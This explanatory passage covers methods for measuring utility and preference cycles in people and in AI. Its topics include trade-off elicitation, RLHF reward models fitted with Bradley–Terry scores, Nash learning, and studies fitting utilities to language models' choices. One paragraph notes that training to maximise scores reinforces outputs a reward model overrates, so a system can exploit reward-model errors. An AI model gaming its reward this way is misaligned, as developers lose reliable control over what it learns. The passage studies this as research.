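The trade-off sequence ran from 6 to 31.5 years, in steps of 5.3, 5.7, 6.1 and 8.4 years. The steps grew because each extra year added less utility than the last. Certainty equivalents implied a somewhat more curved utility function, and matching probabilities a much more curved one. In a similar experiment with money, the trade-off and certainty-equivalent results did not differ significantly, but matching probabilities again implied more curvature.

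These differences fit the hypothesis that sure options and probability matching distort utility, but the experiment could not show that the trade-off results were correct. Everyone answered the trade-off questions first, so practice or fatigue could have contributed to the differences. Only 20 people answered the probability questions about life, and all the outcomes were imaginary.

The method also has practical drawbacks. People must compare two gambles, which they at first found harder than comparing a gamble with a sure amount. Researchers cannot choose where the sequence ends, and in the life experiment they had to leave out four people because no lifespan was long enough to make them indifferent in the last question. Across the two experiments, 16 of 81 people added the same amount each time, which makes utility look linear whether or not it is.

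Errors also carry forward. If someone overstates x₁ by $3, only the step from x₀ to x₁ is wrong, but every later amount builds on the overstated x₁. If errors are independent and equally large, the typical error in the ninth amount is three times that in the first. A researcher can check for errors by repeating the sequence with different reference amounts, or by testing two steps at once. If x₂ with a low reference amount matches x₀ with a higher one, then x₃ with the low reference amount should match x₁ with the higher one. A regret-averse person would pass the second check too, so it tests the spacing of the amounts, not whether the person follows expected utility theory.

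### Incentives and repeatability

When chained questions are played for real money, people have a reason to overstate x₁, because a higher x₁ raises the amounts on offer in later questions. Bleichrodt and colleagues made this harder by asking only for choices. Their computer narrowed down a range for each indifference point and used its midpoint in the next question, so people never typed in an amount that they would see again. At the end of this part of the experiment, they measured x₁ a second time, starting from the original amounts. Anyone who had answered honestly at first and then learned to exaggerate should have given a higher x₁ the second time.

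The average rose from €34.60 to €37.30 in one sequence, mostly because of one person, and fell from €28.50 to €28.30 in the other. Neither change was significant. Simulations by Bleichrodt and colleagues suggested that error carried along the chain was not a serious problem.

They measured two sequences for each of 54 students in Barcelona, paying a flat fee and letting six participants play one choice for real.

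| Chance of E | H and L | Average sequence, x₀ to x₅ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | €16 and €11 | €20, €34.60, €47.80, €62.10, €76.80, €93.30 |
| 1/2 | €17 and €13 | €20, €28.50, €36.60, €44.50, €52.90, €61.30 |

Both average sequences imply nearly straight utility curves. When Bleichrodt and colleagues fitted u(x) = x^b, they got b = 0.98 and b = 1.01. This is good evidence that the method gives repeatable averages, but the evidence that it gives repeatable results for individuals is much weaker. Across the students, the correlation between the two estimates of b was −0.13, which is not significantly different from zero. Twelve students had utility curves that were significantly concave in one sequence and significantly convex in the other. There may have been little real variation to detect, because most people's utility is close to a straight line over amounts this small. Even so, a researcher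 who needs one person's utility function cannot rely on the average.

The students also gave different answers to 28% of the repeated questions in one sequence and 22% in the other. Most of these questions were close to the indifference point, where slips are likely. If each answer has the same chance of being a slip, a 28% reversal rate implies that about 17% of answers were slips.

In the second part of the experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues used the equal utility steps to measure Q. For each person, they found the amount z that made two gambles equally attractive. One gamble paid x₄ with probability p and x₀ otherwise, and the other paid x₃ with the same probability p and z otherwise. Regret theory then gives Q(u(z)) = p/(1 − p), with u(x₀) set to 0 and Q of one step set to 1. For most students Q curved upwards, as regret aversion requires, and power functions with exponents of 1.89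 and 1.73 fitted the averages.

This result is less secure than the measurement of u. Bleichrodt and colleagues first removed seven students whose answers departed too far from regret theory, although they report that other cut-offs led to the same conclusions. Probability weighting could also explain the curved Q. To distinguish the two explanations, they used an even chance, for which regret theory implies z = x₁. The average z among the remaining students was close to x₁, but prospect theory could also explain that if these students gave an even chance a weight of about 0.47. The individually tailored test in 2013 gives another reason to doubt the regret explanation, because it found few of the cycles that a curved Q predicts. These doubts do not affect the estimates of u, which are valid under both theories.

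Under prospect theory, the amounts in a sequence must also be all gains or all losses. In *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues extended the method to measure loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses, without assuming a particular shape for the utility curve.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker took a different approach in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (2001). They kept the easier questions and used prospect theory to correct the answers. In a probability-matching question, they assumed that people treat the sure amount as something they already have. The top prize then looks like a gain and the bottom one like a loss, so people demand a high chance of winning. If a person states a chance p, the corrected utility of the sure amount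 is

u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)],

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses, and λ shows how much more losses count than gains. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker took these from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, including a λ of 2.25, and reported that the correction removed the discrepancy between certainty equivalents and matching probabilities.

A rough calculation with the average answers from the life-years experiment shows both the value and the risk of this approach.

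| Utility from the trade-off method | Uncorrected probability | Corrected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The correction brings the first two values much closer to the trade-off results, but it moves the third from 0.13 too high to 0.14 too low. The weights and λ came from other people's choices among sums of money, and they may not suit a particular patient thinking about years of life. The trade-off method avoids this problem because its weights cancel and do not need to be estimated. However, the correction can be applied to old data and does not require a chain of questions.

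A correction based on the 1992 theory also leaves event-splitting effects in the answers, because that theory does not allow for them.

### Fixed layouts, repeated questions and rankings

Researchers who need only a ranking can use simpler precautions, such as printing every gamble with the same branches in every question. This format also removed most of the dominance violations in Birnbaum's gambles. But people can still have cyclic preferences under a fixed layout, and the choice of layout can affect the ranking.

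Repeating each pair helps researchers separate stable cycles from occasional mistakes, but it does not correct for a framing effect that appears every time or for people who consistently choose a dominated gamble. Repetition also makes experiments longer, which may change how people choose.

Asking for a full ranking removes cycles from the data because a ranking cannot express them. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must drop at least one of these preferences to answer, and the ranking does not show which one. Showing all the options together may also affect how she compares any two of them, since a third option can change the choice between the other two. A ranking is therefore most useful alongside pairwise choices, to check whether the two methods agree.

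### Letting people revise their choices

A researcher can ask people whether they consider their violations of choice axioms mistakes, instead of designing the study to avoid violations. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) used payments to give people a reason to report truthfully which standard axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The same people then chose between lotteries, and if their choices broke an axiom they had selected, they could reconsider. Many wanted to follow the axioms and changed their choices to do so. In a 2019 version of the paper, Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that most of the violations in their sample were mistakes.

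People might accept any rule an experimenter shows them, so the experiment also included control rules. According to Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix, 60% of people selected all six standard axioms and 64.5% selected none of the control rules, so most people were not agreeing to everything. But only 39% selected all six axioms and no controls.

By contrast, Slovic and Tversky reported in 1974 that many people kept violating an axiom of expected utility theory after reading an argument for it. The difference in results may come from how experimenters present the axioms. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that Nielsen and Rehbeck introduced the axioms in abstract terms before showing people their inconsistencies. It says this approach involves some "education" or "preaching", as does a later alternative by Humphrey and Kruse. A person who has just endorsed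 a rule may change a choice to avoid looking inconsistent, even if she still likes her original answer.

Revision is also more informative for some violations than for others. If a person chooses a dominated gamble and accepts that this was a mistake, there is only one way to correct it. But she can repair a cycle among three options by reversing any one of the three choices, and each reversal gives a different transitive ranking. Her decision may depend on which choice the experimenter shows her first. Researchers could test this by varying the order and checking whether people end up with the same ranking.

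### Whether a stable method creates the preference it records

One objection to all these designs is that they can remove inconsistencies without finding a preference that was already there. The objection is weak when one gamble dominates the other, because a gamble with at least as good a chance of paying any given sum or more is better for anyone who wants more money. A layout that leads people to choose it therefore helps them get what they want. No such standard exists when one gamble is safer and the other pays more. In the earlier calculation with separate decision weights, two layouts removed the cycle, but the middle gamble came last under one and first under the other, so at least one of the rankings must have come from the layout.

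A fair test is therefore whether methods that each give stable answers also agree with one another. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* proposes a related test, in which researchers vary how clearly people can see which prizes occur together and check whether this changes the violations people are willing to correct. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* already provides direct evidence on choosing and pricing, from 22 studies in which researchers changed the context of a decision and asked some people to choose and others to state prices.

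In one study, people compared a 50% chance of $50 with a lottery that had an 80% chance of winning $150 and a 20% chance of losing $10. When they chose which ticket to receive, 89% preferred the second lottery. When they imagined owning both and chose which to give up, only 55% kept it. Among people who stated buying or selling prices, 91% and 92% favored the second lottery. Results were similar with real lotteries at one hundredth of the stakes. They were also similar when people only said which ticket they would pay or charge more for, so the difference between choosing and pricing did not come from having to give a number.

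The proposed explanation for this is that choosing and pricing prompt different comparisons. Someone choosing between two cars mainly compares them with each other, while someone pricing a car also considers what similar cars cost. These outside comparisons weaken the effect of the immediate context, but they should do so only if a feature of the options, such as an apartment's size, closely tracks market prices.

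This is consistent with the research on preference reversals, in which pricing caused most of the reversals, because a price can be stable and still give too much weight to some features. In one of the restaurant studies, people considered a four-star restaurant five minutes away and a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away. Among those who chose, 30% preferred the five-star restaurant, rising to 52% when the researchers added another five-star restaurant 45 minutes away. Among those who stated prices, 91% would pay more for dinner at the five-star restaurant without the extra option and 92% with it.

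The prices barely changed, but they ranked the two restaurants in the opposite order from the original choices. Price depends much more on quality than on driving time, and a person can sensibly pay more for a better dinner while preferring to eat nearby. A researcher who picked pricing because it was more stable would conclude that almost everyone preferred the five-star restaurant, although 70% of those choosing between the two picked the other one.

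A small change in percentages can also mean a large change in fitted utility. In another restaurant study, adding an inferior option raised the share who preferred one restaurant from 33% to 63% among people who chose, and from 2% to 6% among people who stated prices. The odds rose by a factor of about 3.5 in the choice group and 3.1 in the pricing group, so Bradley–Terry scores would shift by nearly the same amount in both. The pricing estimate is very imprecise, because only a handful of people account for the 2% and the 6%. The change was not statistically significant, but that does not show that the utilities inferred from prices were stable. The lottery study is stronger evidence of stability, because its odds changed more than sixfold in choice and hardly at all in pricing.

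## Reward models fitted to human comparisons

The trade-off method works for money and years of life because a researcher can adjust the amount until a person is indifferent. AI developers want utilities for video clips, summaries and chatbot replies, which they cannot adjust this way. They therefore use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They ask people which of two outputs is better and fit a reward model to the answers, using Bradley–Terry scores. The reward model is a neural network that can also score outputs nobody has compared. The developers then train the system to produce outputs with high scores.

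### From robot clips to chatbot replies

The modern method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. While the system acted and learned to increase its predicted reward, a person compared pairs of clips of its behavior, each lasting one or two seconds, and a network fitted rewards to the comparisons made so far. A clip's score is the sum of the rewards the network predicts for each moment in it, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts two clips' scores into the probability that a person will prefer one to the other.

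People could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a choice for each clip, or say that they could not compare the two. Christiano and colleagues left the incomparable pairs out of the training data, so the reward model learned nothing from these gaps in people's preferences.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (Christiano et al., 2017) assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted choice rate at 95%, however far apart two scores are, so a mistaken answer on an obvious pair affects the fit less. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

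For language models, raters compare two responses to the same prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) accepts that these data are partly intransitive but still uses the Bradley–Terry model as a "smooth surrogate". When raters' choices form cycles that contradict a trusted reward model, its pipeline corrects those choices or gives them less weight. A reward model that gives each response a single score must disagree with at least one choice in every cycle, so this step can remove real intransitive preferences as easily as mistakes.

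### Three reasons the scores may not fit

Individual raters may have cyclic preferences. Papers proposing alternatives to Bradley–Terry, such as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), often cite Tversky's 1969 experiment as evidence. But later experiments found few stable cycles among gambles, and neither result shows how often people have cyclic preferences among chatbot replies. Most comparison datasets cannot show this either, because the same person rarely judges the same output twice. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% to 15.3%, but for language models acting as judges.

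There is better evidence that raters are unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two datasets in which people gave ratings from 0 to 100. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the same person's ratings of similar prompts differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 cases, compared with 136 of 683 in PRISM. The PRISM results are harder to trust. The reported average difference of 23.7 points would require those 136 cases to differ by nearly 60 points on average, but the average difference among 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges was only 35 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

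Unstable ratings affect the fitted scores even though they are not cycles, because a Bradley–Terry model assigns similar utilities to two outputs when raters often reverse their choice between them. A rater with no opinion and a rater who is torn can produce the same choice rates.

The misfit can also come from pooling raters who each have a consistent ranking. Suppose three equal groups rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB, from best to worst. Pooling them would produce a majority cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. A population in which two thirds of people have this cycle and one third have the opposite one would produce the same rates. If each rater answers only one question, the data cannot show whether all the raters are transitive or none are. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that identifying the different types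 of rater requires rankings of at least three responses.

A developer can sometimes find a best response despite a majority cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if no response beats every other by majority, there must be a cycle. The reverse does not hold, because a cycle can occur among responses that all lose to the same winner. These results do not show how often pooling comparisons produces cycles in real data.

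Ratings can depend on wording. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they judged equivalent, and 16.7% of the 281 rating pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in more technical language. Some raters may have seen real differences between the prompts, so framing may not explain all of the 16.7%.

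The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, a difference that collecting more ratings would not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts are not necessarily more accurate, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

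### Separating scores from cycles

One response to misfit is to change the model. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method, now known as HodgeRank, that measures how much of a set of comparisons any scores can explain. Let Y(A, B) be the log odds of choosing A over B. The method finds the scores s that minimise

Σ w(A, B) × [Y(A, B) − (s(A) − s(B))]²,

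where the sum runs over all compared pairs and w(A, B) is the number of comparisons of that pair. The score differences are one part of the log odds, and what remains is the cyclic part.

In the 80% cycle, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are all ln 4. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the corresponding score differences, which must add up to zero because they lead back to A. With equal weights, the sum to minimise is

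(ln 4 − d₁)² + (ln 4 − d₂)² + (ln 4 − d₃)² = 3(ln 4)² + d₁² + d₂² + d₃².

The terms in 2 × ln 4 cancel because the differences add to zero. The sum is therefore smallest when all three differences are zero. The scores are then equal and leave ln 4 unexplained on every pair, which means the three 80% rates are wholly cyclic.

Most data fall between the extremes. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. The log odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A are 1.39, 1.39 and −0.41, which add up to 2.37. The cyclic part is a third of this sum, 0.79, on each pair. It accounts for 47% of the total squared log odds, so scores fit badly even though the majority choices are transitive.

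A dataset with only two responses per prompt cannot test whether raters would cycle among three responses to the same prompt, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Predicting choices without a score

A developer can instead train a model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model can represent any cycle, but it needs a separate prediction for each pair. Ranking 100 responses takes 4,950 predictions, compared with 100 scores from a reward model.

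The general preference model, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, largely avoids this drawback by giving each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In the simplest case, the list is two numbers that define an arrow of fixed length in a plane, and the log odds that one response is preferred to another are proportional to the sine of the angle from one arrow to the other. Three responses whose arrows are 120 degrees apart form a cycle, and if the log odds are 1.6 times the sine, each response is preferred to the next 80% of the time.

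In a plane, though, no fourth response can beat all three. The other three arrows would have to lie within the half-turn on one side of its arrow, and arrows that form a cycle never fit within a half-turn. Longer lists can represent this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that for lists of any fixed length, there is some cycle whose members no single response can all beat. Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary score, so that a clearly better response can beat every member of any cycle of worse responses.

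They compared the three kinds of model on RewardBench 2, where most tasks require a model to pick the best of four responses. For the general preference model, the figures below are from whichever of its two versions scored better with each language model.

| Language model used | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

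These gains are weak evidence that raters have cyclic preferences. With a longer list of numbers, the hybrid Llama model scored 70.67%, and removing one of its constraints raised this to 71.25%, so minor design choices matter nearly as much as the cyclic part. The Gemma hybrid's cyclic part probably captured some ordinary score information, because its arrows did not average to zero as the theory requires. In a separate test, the hybrid learned cycles better than the general preference model, but Huang and colleagues had built those cycles into the data.

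### Training toward a policy that no other beats

Without scores, the system needs a different training target. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed treating training as a game between two policies, where a policy gives the probability of each response to a prompt. The target is

π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π over π′)].

Nash learning targets the policy with the best win rate against its toughest opponent, and no other policy beats it more than half the time. In the 80% cycle, a policy that always gives response A wins only 20% of the time against one that always gives C. A policy that gives each of the three responses a third of the time wins half the time against any opponent. If one response beats every other response in a majority of comparisons, the target policy always gives that response. In the earlier example where A narrowly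 beats B and C but B beats C 90% of the time, Bradley–Terry ranks B first, while Nash learning picks A.

Munos and colleagues argue that this target also suits a divided population better. Suppose 36% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, while 32% rank them B, C, A and 32% rank them C, A, B. If every pair comes up equally often, A gets the highest Bradley–Terry score, and a system that maximises the score always gives A. If the first two groups swap sizes, that system always gives B, while the Nash policy changes much less.

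| Most common ranking | Highest score | Nash policy: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (36%) | A | 36%, 28%, 36% |
| B, C, A (36%) | B | 36%, 36%, 28% |

The Nash policy's advantage is that it spreads first choices across the three groups, not that it gives more people their first choice. In the first row, always giving A gives 36% of people their first choice, while the Nash policy does so about 33% of the time. In practice, developers penalise a system for moving too far from its starting point, which makes score-based training less abrupt than in this example.

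Nash learning is also harder to run, because each response needs an opponent, which changes during training. In many older algorithms, only the average of all past policies converges to the target, so developers would have to store many copies of a large model. Munos and colleagues avoid this by training against a mixture of the current and initial policies. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers another practical version and reports competitive results with language models. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images.

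There is limited evidence that people prefer the outputs of language models trained with preference models that allow cycles. Munos and colleagues used a language model to judge the summaries in their experiments. Huang and colleagues also used language models as judges and reported a win rate of 46.8% for their full method on the Arena-Hard benchmark, against 40.9% for a similar method with Bradley–Terry scores. They also changed the training algorithm, so the cyclic part of their model may not explain the whole gain.

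### Changing what raters see and hear

The other response is to keep the model and change how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which a van crosses a grid. Each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one, and reaching the destination adds 50. Participants learned these values and then compared pairs of short paths.

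Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the path with the higher score so far. Under an alternative rule, people also consider where each path leads, and prefer the one that falls least short of the best possible play. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this shortfall "regret", but the term is unrelated to regret theory. The two rules favour different paths when, for example, one van has collected more coins but the other is closer to the destination.

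One experiment displayed the relevant number beside each path. Another trained people to follow a rule, and a variant of it moved them to a new game after the training. A third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows the share of choices that fitted each rule.

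| Change | Rule | People: changed, control | Control | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers displayed | Score so far | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers displayed | Least shortfall | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Score so far | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Least shortfall | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Score so far | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
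| Training, new game | Least shortfall | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question only | Score so far | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question only | Least shortfall | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

All the increases were statistically significant, and neither decrease was. The tests used individual choices rather than people as the unit of analysis, so with nine or ten people per group they probably overstate the certainty. The effect of wording was also hard to control. In another version of the game, where tunnels moved the van to random places, a question written to favour one rule shifted choices significantly only toward a different rule.

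Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. This is plausible in the game, because the points fixed the goal in advance. But the trained groups also got a new question, such as which path had the highest score so far. Someone who answers that question is reporting a calculation and may not prefer the path she picks. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, people trained on the score so far averaged 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on the shortfall.

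A better fit did not always produce a better reward function either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted reward functions to the choices and checked whether a system trained with these functions played the game well. Most of the changes helped. Training people in the same game to base their choices on the score so far made the results worse, even though those choices fitted the assumed model much better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this happened because rewards are difficult to recover from such choices.

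Chatbot replies have no known score against which to check a fitted reward. If developers tell raters to judge only accuracy, the choices may become more consistent because raters ignore tone and usefulness. Developers could ask separate groups of raters different reasonable questions and compare the fitted rewards. If the rewards differ, at least some of what they measure depends on the question.

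### When a score is good enough

Bradley–Terry scores take little compute and are easy to optimise, and their inability to represent cycles may matter little if cycles are rare or weak. In a cycle where each response beats the next 55% of the time, any response a developer picks still wins 45% of the time against its strongest rival, compared with only 20% in the 80% cycle. *Skywork-Reward-V2* traces many cycles to near ties and to questions with several defensible answers, where a wrong ranking should matter less.

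Jiang and colleagues give a related example using food. Diners' disagreements may form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet almost all diners prefer the second group to the first. A score model would rank the two groups correctly and be unreliable only within each group. Consistent with this, Bradley–Terry and the general preference model perform almost identically on RewardBench 2 when both use Llama, although that benchmark was not designed to detect cycles.

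The defence is weaker once a system is trained to maximise the scores, because training reinforces outputs that the reward model scores too highly. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons during training partly to stop their system from exploiting such errors. Even if individuals rarely have cyclic preferences, the majority preferences of a divided population can still be cyclic. And if a question leads every rater to favour longer replies, Bradley–Terry can fit the choices perfectly by giving longer replies higher scores.

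## Cycles in language models' choices

Researchers also fit utilities to language models' choices. Unlike a person, a model has no memory of an earlier question unless the prompt contains it, so a researcher can repeat a pair many times without practice, fatigue or a wish to look consistent affecting the answers. Researchers disagree about whether the fitted utilities describe a ranking that the model applies across prompts or only an average over answers that follow no single ranking.

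### How *Utility Engineering* fits a utility function

The best-known case for a real ranking comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short outcomes, including "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They then took each of 23 language models, 18 open and five proprietary, through the same steps:

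1. Draw 500 random pairs, with each outcome in two of them.
2. Ask the model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Ask ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times in the other.
3. Pool the 20 answers into one choice rate for the pair.
4. Fit a Thurstone model to all the rates so far.
5. Choose up to 500 new pairs, mostly outcomes with similar fitted scores and few comparisons, and return to step 2.

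The procedure stops at 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the 124,750 possible ones. The Thurstone model gives each outcome x its own mean μ(x) and its own variance σ²(x), so that

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]).

With two numbers per outcome, 500 outcomes require 1,000 estimates. The mean serves as the outcome's utility. Mazeika and colleagues then checked the fit on other, randomly chosen pairs. The fit is correct on a pair if the language model more often chose the outcome with the higher mean.

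When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it always answered "A", whichever of them was option A. When the sum was $10,000 or $1,000, its answers depended on the content of the options instead. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. Pooling the two orders turns it into a rate of 50%, and they found that this improved the fit for a wide range of models. A constant bias towards "A" would also explain these results, because it would decide only the close pairs and would cancel out in the pooled rate. The model might then slightly prefer the car despite the 50% rate.

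### The results and the unit of the cycle measure

For comparison, Mazeika and colleagues ran the same procedure on random answers.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of answers for the more popular outcome in a pair | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Held-out pairs predicted correctly | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Logarithm of the probability of a cycle | −1.61 | −0.484 |

Random answers score 58.7% on the first measure because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. GPT-4o is clearly better than chance on the other two measures, and the fit improved with scale across the 23 models.

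Mazeika and colleagues also report that the probability of a cycle in a randomly sampled triple falls below 1% in the largest models. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of −1.61 for GPT-4o, which was among the most capable models they tested. If the logarithm is in base 10, −1.61 means about 2.5% and the random figure means 33%. If it is a natural logarithm, they mean 20% and 62%. Strict choices among 500 outcomes can make at most about a quarter of the triples cyclic, so a plain count of cycles cannot give 62%. Base 10 is therefore more likely, but 33% also exceeds that limit. Ties may have counted towards cycles, or the sampled triples may have come mostly from the closely matched pairs that step 5 selects.

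A rate of 2.5% is still low, but 500 outcomes form 20.7 million triples, so it amounts to about half a million cycles. Many of these could be due to sampling noise when the model is nearly indifferent between outcomes.

Another test used lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a score to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the average of its outcomes' scores. For example, if $0 has a score of 0 and $100 has a score of 1, the average is 0.5, so a fitted score of 0.4 is an error of 0.1. Models that did better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had smaller average errors (a correlation of −0.87). The correlation was weaker (−0.68) when models had to supply the probabilities themselves. One such test compared a Democratic win in the 2028 US presidential election with wins by individual candidates.

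This test is stricter than checking for cycles, because a model without cycles can still have Thurstone scores whose spacing disagrees with the stated probabilities. But some error remains even when it is smaller, and a chooser who places every lottery somewhere between its best and worst outcomes will do fairly well without following expected utility theory. The test also does not vary how a lottery's branches are listed, so it would not detect event-splitting effects.

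Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple formulas applied to a model's internal activations, to predict an outcome's utility while the model processed that outcome alone. Because a probe scores each outcome separately, its predictions cannot form a cycle. In the smallest models the probes did little better than chance, but in larger ones they predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. The activations of large models therefore contain enough information to rank outcomes well, though this does not show that a model uses that information when it chooses.

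### Why widely spaced outcomes make cycles rare

Most pairs drawn from the 500 outcomes are easy to rank. For example, a kayak is better than an asteroid impact, and no plausible amount of noise or change of wording will reverse that ranking. Noise usually produces a cycle only when all three outcomes are close in utility, and few triples in such a varied list are that close.

Suppose the 500 outcomes fall into five groups of 100, from terrible to excellent. The model always prefers an outcome from a better group, but it has no preferences within a group and picks either outcome with equal probability. A triple can form a cycle only if all three outcomes come from the same group, which is true of 3.9% of triples. On average, a quarter of those are cyclic, so just under 1% of all triples are.

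| Measure | Five groups, coin tosses within each | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic triples | 1.0% | 2.5%, if the logarithm is in base 10 |
| Random pairs predicted correctly | 90% | 92.0% |
| Average share of answers for the more popular outcome | 92% | 90.3% |

GPT-4o probably has finer preferences than this imaginary model, as the car example suggests. But we cannot tell this from the summary figures, because a model with only five levels of preference would produce nearly the same ones.

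The study's most striking results depend on the spacing between options with similar scores. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives in different countries and fitted a curve to each country's scores, U = a × ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. From these curves they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is exp[(b₁ − b₂)/a], so small errors in the scores become large errors in the rate. With a = 0.5, a difference of 1.15 in b implies ten lives for one, while a difference of 0.35 implies two for one. The curves fitted the scores closely, which suggests that the scores were not arbitrary, but 92% accuracy on random pairs is weak evidence about such close comparisons.

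The same caution applies to the robustness checks by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly when they translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typing errors or changed the option labels. In the five-group example, two sets of utilities would correlate strongly even if the order within every group changed completely.

### Llama models and Tversky's gambles

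A harder test uses options that are close together. Song and colleagues took five sets of gambles from experiments on people, including Tversky's 1969 set, and gave them to ten versions of Meta's open models Llama 2 and Llama 3. Half were base models, which only continue a text, and half were Chat or Instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to answer users.

Song and colleagues gave each model every pair in both orders, with ten random seeds and in six formats. The formats gave the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage, and the prize as a bare number, with a dollar sign or with the word "dollars". This made 60,000 choices in total. For each model, gamble set and format, they pooled the two orders, which left 20 answers per pair, and calculated two Bayes factors. One compared weak stochastic transitivity with a statistical model that allows any choice rates, and the other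 compared a mixture of transitive rankings with that same statistical model. Neither condition implies the other, as the examples of the two advisers showed.

Song and colleagues found substantial evidence of a transitivity violation in only 11 of 600 Bayes factors, all for Chat or Instruct versions of the models. At first sight, this is better evidence for transitivity than a low rate of cycles in choices among items like kayaks and asteroids, because the models chose between gambles of a kind Tversky had designed to produce cycles.

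But a model can pass both tests without having any preferences. If it always picks the option printed first, pooling the two orders gives exactly 50% for every pair, which satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and every triangle inequality. Base models may have passed for this reason. If so, further training did not make their choices less coherent, only decisive enough to violate one of these conditions. A model could also pass by always choosing the larger prize regardless of the chance of winning, because that rule is transitive.

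One of the five sets, at least as Song and colleagues print it, was also easier than Tversky's version. It includes a 12/24 chance of $4.50, which dominates both a 10/24 chance of $4.24 and an 11/24 chance of $4.00. None of Tversky's gambles dominated another.

### Testing for one ordering

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reached a different conclusion about seven open models. They gave each model four tasks with 50 items each: choosing the funnier joke, the larger US city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person a self-driving car should sacrifice. The models compared every pair of items repeatedly, in both orders and under four wordings of the instructions, with random letters labelling the items.

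Their test is based on strong stochastic transitivity. They sorted the items by average win rate and checked every triple A, B, C in that order. If A beat C less often than A beat B or B beat C, they recorded the shortfall from the larger of those two rates, and otherwise they recorded zero. Sampling noise produces some shortfalls even when a chooser is perfectly consistent, so they fitted a curve that predicts how often one item beats another from the gap between their average win rates. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and compared the average shortfall in the simulations with the observed one.

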